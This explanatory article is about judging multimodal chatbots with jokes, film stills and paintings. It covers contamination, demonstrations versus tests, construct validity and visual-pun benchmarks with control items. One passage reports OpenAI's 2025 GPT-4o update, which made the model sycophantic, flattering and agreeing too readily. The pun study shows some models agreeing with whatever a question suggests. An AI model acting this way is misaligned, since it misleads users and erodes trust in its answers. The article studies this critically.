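# Testing multimodal chatbots informally with jokes, film stills and paintings

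## What informal probing is and where it came from

A multimodal chatbot accepts images as well as text and answers in text. People who want to know how good one is often skip the published scores and show it a few pictures of their own, such as a cartoon to explain, a frame from a film or an abstract painting. Informal probing means judging a chatbot by a handful of self-chosen tasks like these, with no fixed protocol or scoring scheme. Hobbyists, journalists and researchers do it, and the companies that build chatbots have used similar pictures to introduce their products.

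In a recent example, *Does AI understand chess humour?* (2026), Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess publisher ChessBase, showed ChatGPT two cartoons and asked what it thought of them. The joke in one cartoon depended on the caption "CHECK, MATE!". ChatGPT explained that a check is also a restaurant bill, so the comma changes the end of a chess game into "The bill, my friend". Friedel also asked about the king's expression, and thought ChatGPT's description of a startled face with wide eyes was "not at all bad".

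The other cartoon shows a bishop and a rook painting the lines on a tennis court. Because a bishop can only move diagonally, its line runs the wrong way. ChatGPT's first answer described the pieces as invading the court and cracking it. Friedel told it to think of how bishops and rooks move. Its reply described movement as "the entire joke" but explained the lines as damage left by two pieces shifting a small box. It produced the right explanation, that the rook was suited to the job and the bishop was not, only after he told it that the pieces were drawing the lines of the court.

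Friedel concluded that chatbots can interpret cartoons but miss much that people see at once, and that they pick up the point when someone talks it through with them, as a ten-year-old would. He left open whether they find anything funny. These conclusions are fair within limits, and he says himself that the experiments were not conclusive. ChatGPT got one of the two cartoons on its first answers and both after hints, but by then Friedel had supplied the movement and the lines, and ChatGPT had only to put them together. The success without hints is also somewhat weak evidence, since the pun is in the two-word caption, and a program could have explained most of it without the drawing. The cracked tennis court is hard to reconcile with his further claim that these systems "easily pass the Turing Test" on such material, meaning that a judge could not tell them from a person in conversation.

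### From picture to answer

The part of the chatbot that does the work is a vision-language model, which turns an image and a question into a written answer. Companies publish few details of their own models, but the usual design has three stages. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Another component converts those vectors into the form in which the language model represents words, so that the picture and the question make up one sequence. The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. In symbols, with $t_k$ for the $k$-th token:

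$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_k P(t_k \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

Some earlier systems instead used one model to describe the picture and a text-only model to read the description. *The Dawn of LMMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions this design in its survey of earlier work. The text-only model had no access to anything the description left out.

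Because the software draws each token at random, the same picture and question can produce a different answer the next time. Each token also depends on both the image and the words already written, and the model was trained on an enormous amount of text, so a given sentence may not be based on the picture. Once an answer has mentioned a chicken stir-fry, for example, rice is a likely next ingredient whether or not the photograph shows any.

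Three terms help in comparing tests. An item is one picture and the question asked about it. A run is one answer to one item, given in a new conversation. Friedel's test therefore had two items with one run each, and his hints were further turns in the same conversation. The construct is the ability the tester wants to measure, which in Friedel's test was something like understanding visual humour.

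A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. *AI and humour, is it a laughing matter?*, from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, describes one that a Cornell University team built from hundreds of entries in The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. Models and humans had the same three tasks: match a joke to its cartoon, pick the winning caption, and explain why a winning caption is funny. Friedel's cartoons also test whether a model understands humour, but they could be used to rank two chatbots only if both received the same hints.

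Contamination is the presence of a test picture, or of text about it, in a model's training data. The worry is older than chatbots. In *Recurrent Computations in Cortex*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the lecturer gave a Microsoft captioning program a tourist photograph, and it produced a caption that read, roughly, a group of people in front of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The caption was impressive by the standards of a decade earlier, but the lecturer pointed out that the training data probably held a "gazillion" pictures of almost exactly the same tower.

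To check whether exam questions were in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes. OpenAI acknowledges that a small change of wording defeats this search. Searching for strings of text also doesn't help with a visual joke that many people have explained in different words.

### A photograph of a president, and what followed

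The idea of judging a machine by whether it understands a funny picture predates any machine that could attempt it. Andrej Karpathy's *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012) is a short essay built around one photograph. According to Eversberg's *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (2024), Pete Souza took it on 9 August 2010 in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas, where Barack Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself and the president jokingly put a toe on the scale.

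Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, listed what a viewer has to understand to find the photo funny. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A man is standing on a scale, which appears as only a few white pixels against a pale background. Obama is pressing on the scale with his foot, and because a scale measures force, the reading will be too high. The man cannot see the foot, and people are touchy about their weight, so in a few seconds he will be confused. The onlookers in the background are smiling because they foresee this, and the prank is funnier because the president is playing it.

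No program in 2012 could attempt the exercise. Karpathy wrote that the tests of the time required either one label per image (ImageNet) or labels with boxes around the objects (Pascal VOC). He called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task, doubted that more data and better training would be enough, and suspected that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world. His account of what understanding the picture requires has held up much better than his forecast. Within eleven years, a model with no body, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token, was explaining visual jokes.

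The photograph is now nearly useless as a test because Karpathy's essay gives the answer, and copies of the essay have been on the web since 2012. A chatbot that explains the toe on the scale may be repeating what he wrote.

Sceptics used their own footage to check the field's claims. The blog post *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016) responded to claims that computers now recognised images better than people. The blogger downloaded ResNet-50, a leading model trained on ImageNet, and ran it on film shot in the street and the office corridors. As in informal probing today, the tester chose new pictures and the results could embarrass the model's promoters, but the model could not yet hold a conversation.

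The *GPT-4 Technical Report* brought back jokes as test material in March 2023. It prints several pictures with the exact questions and answers. In one, a smartphone has a bulky blue VGA plug, the old connector for computer monitors, in its charging port, and the question was "What is funny about this image? Describe it panel by panel." GPT-4's answer described each panel and attributed the humour to the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated connector into a small, modern phone. The report also includes a picture of a man ironing on the roof of a moving taxi ("What is unusual about this image?"), a tray of chicken nuggets arranged as a world map under a caption about the beauty of the earth from space, and a comic about researchers who improve neural networks by stacking more layers.

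The answers are good and startled people, but they are weaker as evidence. The questions reveal that something is funny or unusual, and OpenAI took at least two of the pictures from public websites. The picture of the ironing man could have been in GPT-4's training data, most of which ends in September 2021, because the web address printed under it contains the date December 2016. Sceptics also couldn't try other pictures, because image input was still a research preview and closed to the public, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*.

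### Demonstrations and tests

The best-known picture from the GPT-4 launch was a photograph of the inside of a refrigerator, not a joke. Andrew Mayne, an OpenAI engineer who had also become the company's science communicator, explains in *GPT-4 Vision Refrigerator Demo* how he came to take it. Benchmark names bored journalists, so he wanted one simple example that anyone would understand. Late one night just before the launch, he got hungry and went downstairs to the refrigerator. He remembered an old demonstration in which IBM's Watson suggested recipes from a typed list of ingredients, so he photographed the shelves and asked GPT-4 what he could make. GPT-4 gave him several suggestions. His bosses loved the example, and news media repeated the picture to illustrate what the new model could do.

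Mayne says openly that he looked for a task that would be clear, useful and likely to work. He knew that a maze or a *Where's Waldo?* page, where the viewer has to search the image, was harder for the model than it looked, and he did not want an elaborate set-up. The selection was in his choice of task, and he mentions no failed attempts that he threw away.

A demonstration is an example chosen to show something working, while a test is a trial that could have failed and whose failure the tester would have reported. Readers often cannot tell which they are looking at, because they cannot see how someone chose the picture or what that person would have done with a bad answer. Suppose a model can explain one visual joke in five. Someone who tries ten jokes and publishes the best answer has about an 89 percent chance ($1 - 0.8^{10}$) of having a success to show. That answer would look the same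 if the model could explain every joke.

Demonstrations show that a result is possible, and Yang and colleagues make the best argument for them. In September 2023, their team at Microsoft published a collection, with 124 figures, of what an early version of GPT-4V, the vision version of GPT-4, could do. They write that they mainly selected interesting examples, that this is less rigorous than a benchmark, and that the abilities shown may not work consistently. They chose this approach because a few unlucky attempts can lead people to overlook an ability that a model has. That is a real risk with a new kind of system, and a benchmark designed for the previous kind would miss the ability too.

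They also tried to keep out memorised answers by writing their questions from scratch and looking for pictures that were not online or that dated from after April 2023, and they promised to mark the exceptions. This proved difficult with jokes. One of the four examples in their figure on humour is the picture of a shouting woman beside an unimpressed cat at a dinner table, which is described in GPT-4V's answer as a meme template widely used and recognised on the internet. Another, in which Kermit the Frog puts off a task until nine because it is already five past eight, also appears in *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) with the same question, "Can you explain this meme?"

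Pictures from demonstrations often become test items. A month after the GPT-4 launch, *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the open model LLaVA, gave the chicken-nugget map to LLaVA and two other models and printed their answers beside GPT-4's. LLaVA explained the joke, while a model called OpenFlamingo described the picture as "a chicken nugget on the International Space Station". In *Dimple* (2025), one model explained the contrast between the food and the planet when its answer was randomly sampled, but only described the tray when it wasn't. The picture was still in use in September 2026, in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), which prints the answers obtained with two techniques meant to reduce false descriptions. One of those answers described the tray of chicken as a cartoon of a pizza shop.

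By then GPT-4's explanation of the nugget map had been public for three and a half years, so a model may have read it. A correct explanation is therefore little evidence that the model understood the image, but an answer about a pizza shop is still a clear failure.

The other large informal study of September 2023 was much closer to a test. In *Multimodal Analysis of Google Bard*, Noever and Noever (2023) gave 64 visual tasks to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tried many of the same pictures on ChatGPT. They mostly opened with "What is this image?" to avoid giving hints, favoured pictures they thought unlikely to be in the training data, and included the failures in the paper. Bard read a distorted security code that ChatGPT got wrong. But it mistook an elephant made of typed characters for a Pokémon, recommended a rook move in the game of Go, and described a montage of snakes, war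 and surgery as serene. ChatGPT chose "anger" for the montage, as human raters had. Google and OpenAI have long since replaced both models, so these results apply only to the 2023 versions.

The Noevers gave Bard a photograph of a refrigerator, and it proposed a chicken stir-fry with rice. They could not find chicken or rice in the photograph, apart from some fast-food logos, and remarked that any language model can write recipes. A reader who saw only the recipe would have called it a success. Mayne's demonstration has the same problem, since dinner suggestions look plausible whether or not the model has correctly identified the food on the shelves.

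In another task, the Noevers asked Bard where to add oil to the engine in a photograph. Bard mentioned a cap labelled "OIL", a word that is not clearly visible in the picture. They then asked ChatGPT much the same question without the picture and got a reasonably similar answer. This check took perhaps a minute and was more informative than testing Bard on ten more engines would have been. The study has no scoring scheme. Its verdicts are remarks in a column of notes, such as "Good reasoning", and another pair of graders might well have written different ones.

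### Why jokes, stills and paintings

Karpathy's list explains most of the appeal. Explaining a visual joke seems to require sight, knowledge of the world and inference together, and the explanation fails if any of them is missing. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about memes, which require cultural knowledge, an understanding of the visual elements and how they relate to the text, and a sense of the intended effect. A film still prompts the viewer to work out what has just happened and what the characters want. An abstract painting has no objects to name, so a chatbot seems to have to rely on looking alone.

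The answers are also easy to interpret. Anyone can notice, without training, that ChatGPT has mistaken painted lines for cracks. Updating the test takes almost no work, and much less time than a team needs to revise a benchmark. *Progress in the artificial "comprehension" of humor* (2026) describes a hobbyist's standing list of jokes, in words rather than pictures. Early models were very bad at explaining them, and some responded that the jokes were written wrongly. When models began to manage the easy ones, the hobbyist added a couple of subtler jokes. Even the largest models the hobbyist could access failed to explain these until 28 February 2026.

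However, a chatbot can often answer questions about these pictures without using all three abilities. A caption can give away the joke, and a chatbot that recognizes a famous painting can draw on its title and what has been written about it. The Noevers gave ChatGPT a still from *Raiders of the Lost Ark* of a man with a bag in his hand, and asked what he would do next with the bag. It named the film and recounted the scene, in which Indiana Jones swaps a bag of sand for a golden idol. They correctly marked the answer as right, but ChatGPT could have given it by working out only which film the still came from.

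## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Friedel showed ChatGPT two cartoons and drew a conclusion about chatbots and cartoons in general. Whether two cartoons are enough depends on what he wanted to claim. The same answer can settle one claim and give almost no evidence for another, so it makes sense to decide on the claim before choosing pictures.

### Four claims about one cartoon

The weakest claim someone could make after showing a chatbot Friedel's cartoon of the bishop and the rook painting a tennis court is that the chatbot can explain this cartoon at least once. One correct explanation is enough to support that claim, provided it came from the picture and not, as in Friedel's case, mostly from hints. His article now explains the joke, so someone repeating the test could redraw the cartoon with a knight, whose line would turn a corner, and keep the drawing offline until the test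 is over.

A bolder claim is that the chatbot reliably explains cartoons of this kind. The tester then has to say what the kind is, because the cartoon of the bishop on the tennis court could count as a cartoon about chess, about sport, or about a character who keeps to the rules of one activity while doing another. The tester also needs a success rate on a number of different cartoons of that kind, picked by some rule and not because the chatbot seemed likely to explain them. Twenty runs on the bishop cartoon would only measure how often the chatbot explains that one drawing.

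To show that one chatbot explains cartoons better than another, a tester has to give both the same cartoons, with the same wording, the same number of times. If only one explains the tennis court cartoon, that is a poor basis for ranking them, because the result could easily reverse on the next run. The difference has to be larger than chance would produce. The cartoons also can't be too easy, because if both chatbots explain every one correctly, their scores tie even when one writes much better explanations.

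Comparing answers in pairs may help to break such ties. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether correct solutions to tasks that have become too easy for models can be used to predict how well each model will do on harder ones. The tasks were in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. When a judge model compared the solutions in pairs, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the tied scores alone. Scoring each solution separately did not reliably improve on the tied scores. The method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, and none of the tasks involved humour. Still, a tester with two sets of correct explanations will probably learn more by reading them side by side than by giving each a mark.

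The most ambitious claim is that the chatbot has a general ability, such as understanding humour. Evidence for this would have to come from many sorts of joke and from tasks other than explaining them. For example, the chatbot might have to change a detail so that a joke no longer works, or recognise that an ordinary picture of two people painting a court contains no joke. The tester also has to define "understanding humour", because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

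### What one success or one failure shows

A single unaided success refutes the claim that chatbots cannot do something, however many failures came before it. If a critic holds that no chatbot can explain the tennis court, for example, one correct explanation of a redrawn version is enough to prove the critic wrong. Luck is unlikely to account for a correct explanation. A chatbot guessing at random would get a four-option multiple-choice question right one time in four, but it would hardly ever produce "the knight's line turns a corner because knights move that way" by accident.

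One failure doesn't refute the claim that a chatbot can explain the cartoon. A chatbot that explains it on four runs in five will fail on the rest, and the tester may have seen one of those. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording and errors in reading off the answer as other causes of failure, and describes a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis".

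When every model fails a question, the question itself may be defective. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave 12 models 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. On 695 questions, no model gave a correct answer. The team checked these by hand and found that 27.8 percent were defective, because the official answer was wrong, the question was ambiguous, or the scoring rule could not recognise a correct answer.

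Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers warn that good performance may not reflect competence, but treat bad performance as proof that competence is missing. In one example, an earlier study had found that people handled sentences with nested clauses better than models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Some models also fail a problem when they have to answer at once but solve it when they can work through intermediate steps, so a tester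 who tries only a chatbot's fastest setting learns little about what the chatbot cannot do.

A useful rule from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is that a model's failure shows an inability only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has the ability. The paper's example is language models' trouble with the letters in "strawberry". The software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model receives it, so the trouble is more like bad eyesight than bad reasoning. Friedel's tennis court may be a similar case, since a person who mistook the painted lines for cracks would also have missed the joke.

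The asymmetry applies only to the weakest claim. For a claim about reliability, failures count as much as successes, and as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, passing a single test does not establish a capacity. Some arguments about what chatbots can do are about the meaning of "can", which Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat as a philosophical question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises their account as saying that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that standard, a chatbot that explains the tennis court in only one of ten runs lacks the capability, even though it did explain the cartoon in that run. Two people may therefore agree on what the chatbot did and still disagree about whether it can explain the cartoon.

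### From one joke to understanding humour

If a colleague looks at the tennis court cartoon, laughs and says that of course the bishop had to go diagonally, we accept that she understands this sort of joke without showing her nine more. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is reasonable. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. School exams rely on this, because it means a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

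The argument can be made precise. An interpretation $f$ of a concept labels each possible example 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of examples for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

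A person who answers every question in a test correctly must have the concept if every way that people misunderstand it leads to at least one wrong answer. This may not hold for a model, which could misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does and still answer every question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could apply concepts they could define, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had the definition right, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example, and as often when asked to edit one. For judging whether a given example fits the concept, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on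 a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models were wrong on roughly 28 percent of these questions. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

The weak point is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues give no human scores. They answer the objection that people might fail these tasks too with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make. But many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably overlook it in a Reddit post. Newer models have replaced all seven models tested, so the percentages are out of date, but the question about the premise remains.

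The evidence for jokes is more direct, though it covers only written ones. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) replaced the word that carried a pun's double meaning with an unrelated word. In their opening example, "attention" became "ukulele", which destroys the pun. These substitutions often misled the models of the time, including GPT-4o, because the models associated puns with familiar sentence patterns. A correct explanation of the original pun was therefore weaker evidence of understanding from these models than from a person, because a person would notice that "ukulele" made no sense.

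Psychologists have a formal condition for using one test on two groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, apply it to language models. With $X$ for the test result, $\xi$ for the ability and $g$ for the group, measurement invariance requires that

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of results. In other words, a person and a chatbot with the same understanding of humour should have the same chance of explaining the tennis court. This is unlikely to hold. A chatbot may have read thousands of chess jokes, which raises its chance, and may be bad at following thin lines, which lowers it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, likewise warns against assuming that a test validated on people is valid for models. A model could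 score low on a sexism questionnaire and still behave in a biased way.

None of this requires a model to get jokes the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf object to the assumption that a different method can't be a competent one. If a model works out what is funny in an unfamiliar way, and its method also works on new cartoons, it has a good claim to the ability. The tester needs more than one cartoon to find out how far the success extends.

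### Formal benchmarks have the same faults

Construct validity is the degree to which a test result supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. Explaining one cartoon has low construct validity as a test of understanding humour, and a published benchmark is not necessarily much better. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that benchmark scores look like direct measurements but are also inferences that depend on a theory of what being capable means.

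Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they measured, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that happened to be easily available, much as a hobbyist might use whatever cartoons are at hand. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These figures are somewhat rough, since the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that they coded twice.

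Another problem with image benchmarks is that a model can often answer without the picture, as the Noevers' question about engine oil had already shown on a small scale. Yuan and colleagues gave five models only the text of the questions in their 18 benchmarks. They removed 40.7 percent of the questions because the models' average accuracy on them was above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes-or-no questions. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that in every case the text alone contributed more to the models' scores than adding the images did.

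Careful construction helps make a test depend on its images. The makers of MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions, had filtered out questions that models could answer without the image. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on it with and without the images. On 20.2 percent of the questions, the images made no difference to the models' average accuracy, only slightly more than the 17.0 percent expected from coincidence alone. On 134 questions, all the models' readable answers matched each other but differed from the official answer. Some of those official answers are probably wrong, though the three models also tended to make the same mistakes.

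How much these faults matter again depends on the claim. After removing more than two thirds of the questions, Yuan and colleagues found that the ranking of 27 models had hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order). Some of that agreement is automatic, because the remaining questions were part of the original set. Still, it suggests that a faulty benchmark can support the claim that one model is better than another while giving a poor idea of how well either understands pictures. A handful of home-made cartoons is too small a set even to rank models.

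### The case for informal probing

Informal probing makes contamination easier to avoid, because a tester can draw a new cartoon and use it the same day. It can also turn up things that nobody planned to look for, while a benchmark records only what its designers decided to score. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI, the formal evaluations generally looked good, as did trials with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. These testers had noticed something that the scores missed, though they were worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy.

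Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied informal probing, popularly called vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They surveyed 51 volunteers, of whom 82 percent said they tested models this way and 86 percent had come across a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The volunteers came from social media and only 6 percent were non-technical, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded from the survey and the comparisons that people personalize both what they ask and how they judge the answer.

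They then tested whether this changes the result. They took 100 problems from each of two coding benchmarks and wrote descriptions of four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote each problem as that user might have put it. As a control, they also used versions reworded without any information about the user. Two models answered each version. If only one solution was correct, it won. Otherwise, judge models compared the two answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, from that user's point of view.

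For the beginner, on one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3 percent of comparisons with the original problems and 77 percent with the personalised ones. It won 6 percent with the control versions, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions to the original problems, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long answers like a tutor's. For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's win rate fell from 91 to 58 percent with personalisation. When two Qwen models were compared for the beginner, the win rate was 54 percent with both the original and the personalised problems.

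This is good evidence that a standard question can hide differences that matter to a particular user. It also suggests that informal probing is stronger than it looks when the claim being tested is narrow. Someone who wants a chatbot to explain cartoons to a ten-year-old, and tries it on cartoons the child likes, has a test with high construct validity, because the claim is only about that use. The same test would be much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot suits anyone else.

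The study has serious limits, some of which Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only coding problems with a single question and answer, and no images. The judges were models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the two models being compared here. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the problems, although the results were mostly similar when a Qwen model did so. Six graduate students checked a sample of the judgments and mostly agreed with the judge models on the original problems. On the personalised problems, which produced the 77 percent figure, the sample had only eight comparisons and the result was inconclusive.

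### Probing without a claim in mind

Sometimes a tester has no claim to test yet and only wants to know what a new chatbot is like. Hwang and colleagues' *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (2023) describes a systematic way to do this. It borrows from grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build their conclusions from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis.

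The procedure has five phases. First, the team collected 21 images, including graphs, tables, photographs and pages of papers, and asked for a description of each in two different ways, which gave 42 passages. They chose images with features that interested them and added more when something surprising came up. Second, they skimmed the passages and took notes. Third, they read every passage closely, compared related ones, such as all those about graphs, and wrote down recurring patterns with quotations as evidence. This produced 51 preliminary themes, among them hallucination and numerical reasoning. Fourth, they split, merged and redefined the themes until they had 94. Finally, they went through all the passages again to apply the finished list.

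The last pass is the most useful part for a hobbyist. Someone who notices that a chatbot invents captions, for example, has to recheck every answer for invented captions, including the answers that seemed fine at first. The team's caution is also worth copying. The model, which they called GPT-Vision, correctly described a table in which error rates fell as the amount of training data grew. They warned that this might be a coincidence, since more data usually improves a model and GPT-Vision might have given the same description without reading the numbers.

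The procedure can show that a behaviour occurs and suggest what to test next. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because Hwang and colleagues picked the images for their interesting features. A tester who notices a pattern this way should check it on new pictures.

### Writing the claim down

It is easy to adjust a claim to fit the answers after seeing them. A tester may put a failure on the tennis court example down to poor eyesight, but treat a success as evidence of a sense of humour. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that institutions specify their standards of evidence before testing where feasible, and the advice also suits hobbyists. Sühr and colleagues add a condition from the psychologist Paul Meehl, that a test should put the theory in "grave danger". A pass is weak evidence of an ability if the chatbot would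 probably have passed without it.

A few sentences are enough. The threshold can be modest, but the tester should have a reason for it. Suppose the claim is that a chatbot explains more than half of the cartoons of a certain kind, and the test has 20 of them. A chatbot that explains exactly half in the long run would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so 15 is a sensible pass mark. For the tennis court and its relatives, the statement might read:

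> Without hints, this chatbot explains more than half of new cartoons in which a character follows the rules of one game while doing something else. The test uses 20 such cartoons, all unpublished, and runs each one once. An explanation passes if it names both the rule and the detail in the drawing that follows from it. Fewer than 15 passes would count against the claim, as would a similar explanation when the chatbot is given a version of the drawing without the joke, or the question without any picture. The claim does not extend to other kinds of humour or to other chatbots.

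## Testing with jokes and visual puns

Visual puns are convenient test items because they have only a few parts, all of which a tester can write down in advance. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a cartoon of two pears holding hands, captioned "We make a great pear". The pun word, "pear", is in the caption, while the alternative word, "pair", appears nowhere in the cartoon. The literal sense is the fruit, and the figurative sense is a couple, suggested by the held hands. The joke works because the two words sound the same and the drawing shows both senses at once.

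The pears' caption, "We make a great pear", is a sound-alike pun, and like Friedel's "CHECK, MATE!", it is obviously a pun even without the drawing. In a same-spelling pun, one word has two meanings, as when an electric fan waves a glow stick above the caption "I'm a big fan of yours". Without the picture, that caption is an ordinary sentence, so a chatbot that explains the joke has probably used the picture, although one that knows it should look for a pun could guess from the word "fan".

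A chatbot can notice a joke, explain how it works, or produce one of its own. In *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey of research on visual humour, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the field's tests along these lines and warn that progress in noticing jokes doesn't automatically carry over to explaining or producing them. In the pear example, noticing means saying that there is a pun. Explaining means getting from "pear" to "pair" and connecting it with the held hands. Producing means inventing a similar pun, which is hard to use as a test because people disagree about what is funny and the chatbot may be repeating an old joke.

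### Why real jokes are not enough

If a tester shows a chatbot only visual puns and asks whether each picture contains a pun, a program that always says "yes" will get a perfect score. The tester also needs control pictures that contain no pun. The best control is the other half of a minimal pair, a copy of the joke with only the feature that makes it work changed. If the jokes were cartoons and the controls were holiday photographs, a chatbot could get everything right by recognising cartoons.

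Humour researchers have built controls like this for at least a decade. *We Are Humor Beings* (2015) collected 3,028 funny and 3,372 unfunny scenes, then made versions of funny scenes with some objects replaced. According to *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), closely matched pairs have since become more common in humour datasets, most of which contain only text.

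Xu and colleagues built MultiPun, a benchmark of visual puns. They took pairs of sound-alike words from a pronouncing dictionary and words with two meanings from a lexical database, then kept only common words for things that can be drawn. GPT-4o wrote a caption, a description of the picture and an explanation of the joke, and an image generator made the picture. This produced 445 puns, with 194 based on sound-alike words and 251 on words with two meanings.

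Each pun has two controls, making 890 controls in all. One keeps the picture but replaces the pun word with a plain statement of the hidden meaning, as in "We make a great romantic couple". The other puts an unrelated object in both the caption and the picture, so the picture shows two bananas holding hands and the caption reads "We make a great banana". Three doctoral students checked every item, and an item stayed in the benchmark if at least two of them accepted it.

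Xu and colleagues gave eleven models three tasks. In the first, the model said whether an item was a pun. In the second, it also named the pun word and the alternative word. In the third, it explained the joke and gave all four parts. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results. They also asked each question both ways, whether the item was a pun and whether it was a non-pun, because some models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

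One open model, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, almost always gave the answer that the question favoured. It labelled 96.9 percent of the sound-alike puns as puns when the question favoured that answer, and fewer than 5 percent when it favoured the opposite. The wording affected the commercial models much less, but they still labelled far too many non-puns as puns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 97.4 percent of the sound-alike puns but correctly rejected only 13.4 percent of their controls. Reversing the question doubled its correct rejections, but only to about 27 percent.

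### What one correct "yes" is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a "yes" depends on there being a pun. It divides the hit rate, the share of puns that get a "yes", by the false-alarm rate, the share of controls that get one:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{pun})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no pun})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a "yes" is equally likely for puns and controls, so it carries no information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 13.4 percent of the controls and answered "yes" to the other 86.6 percent, so its ratio is $0.974/0.866 \approx 1.1$. The table gives this ratio for the newest commercial models in the study, using the sound-alike puns and the question biased towards "pun".

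| Model | Task | "Yes" to puns (%) | "Yes" to controls (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 97.4 | 86.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes or no | 97.9 | 73.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes or no | 93.3 | 62.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain | 96.9 | 64.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Explain | 96.9 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Explain | 79.4 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

Suppose someone can't see the pictures and knows only that half of them are puns. A "yes" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would raise that person's confidence that a given picture is a pun from 50 to 53 percent. A "yes" from GPT-5.1 in the explaining task would raise it to 90 percent. The odds after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

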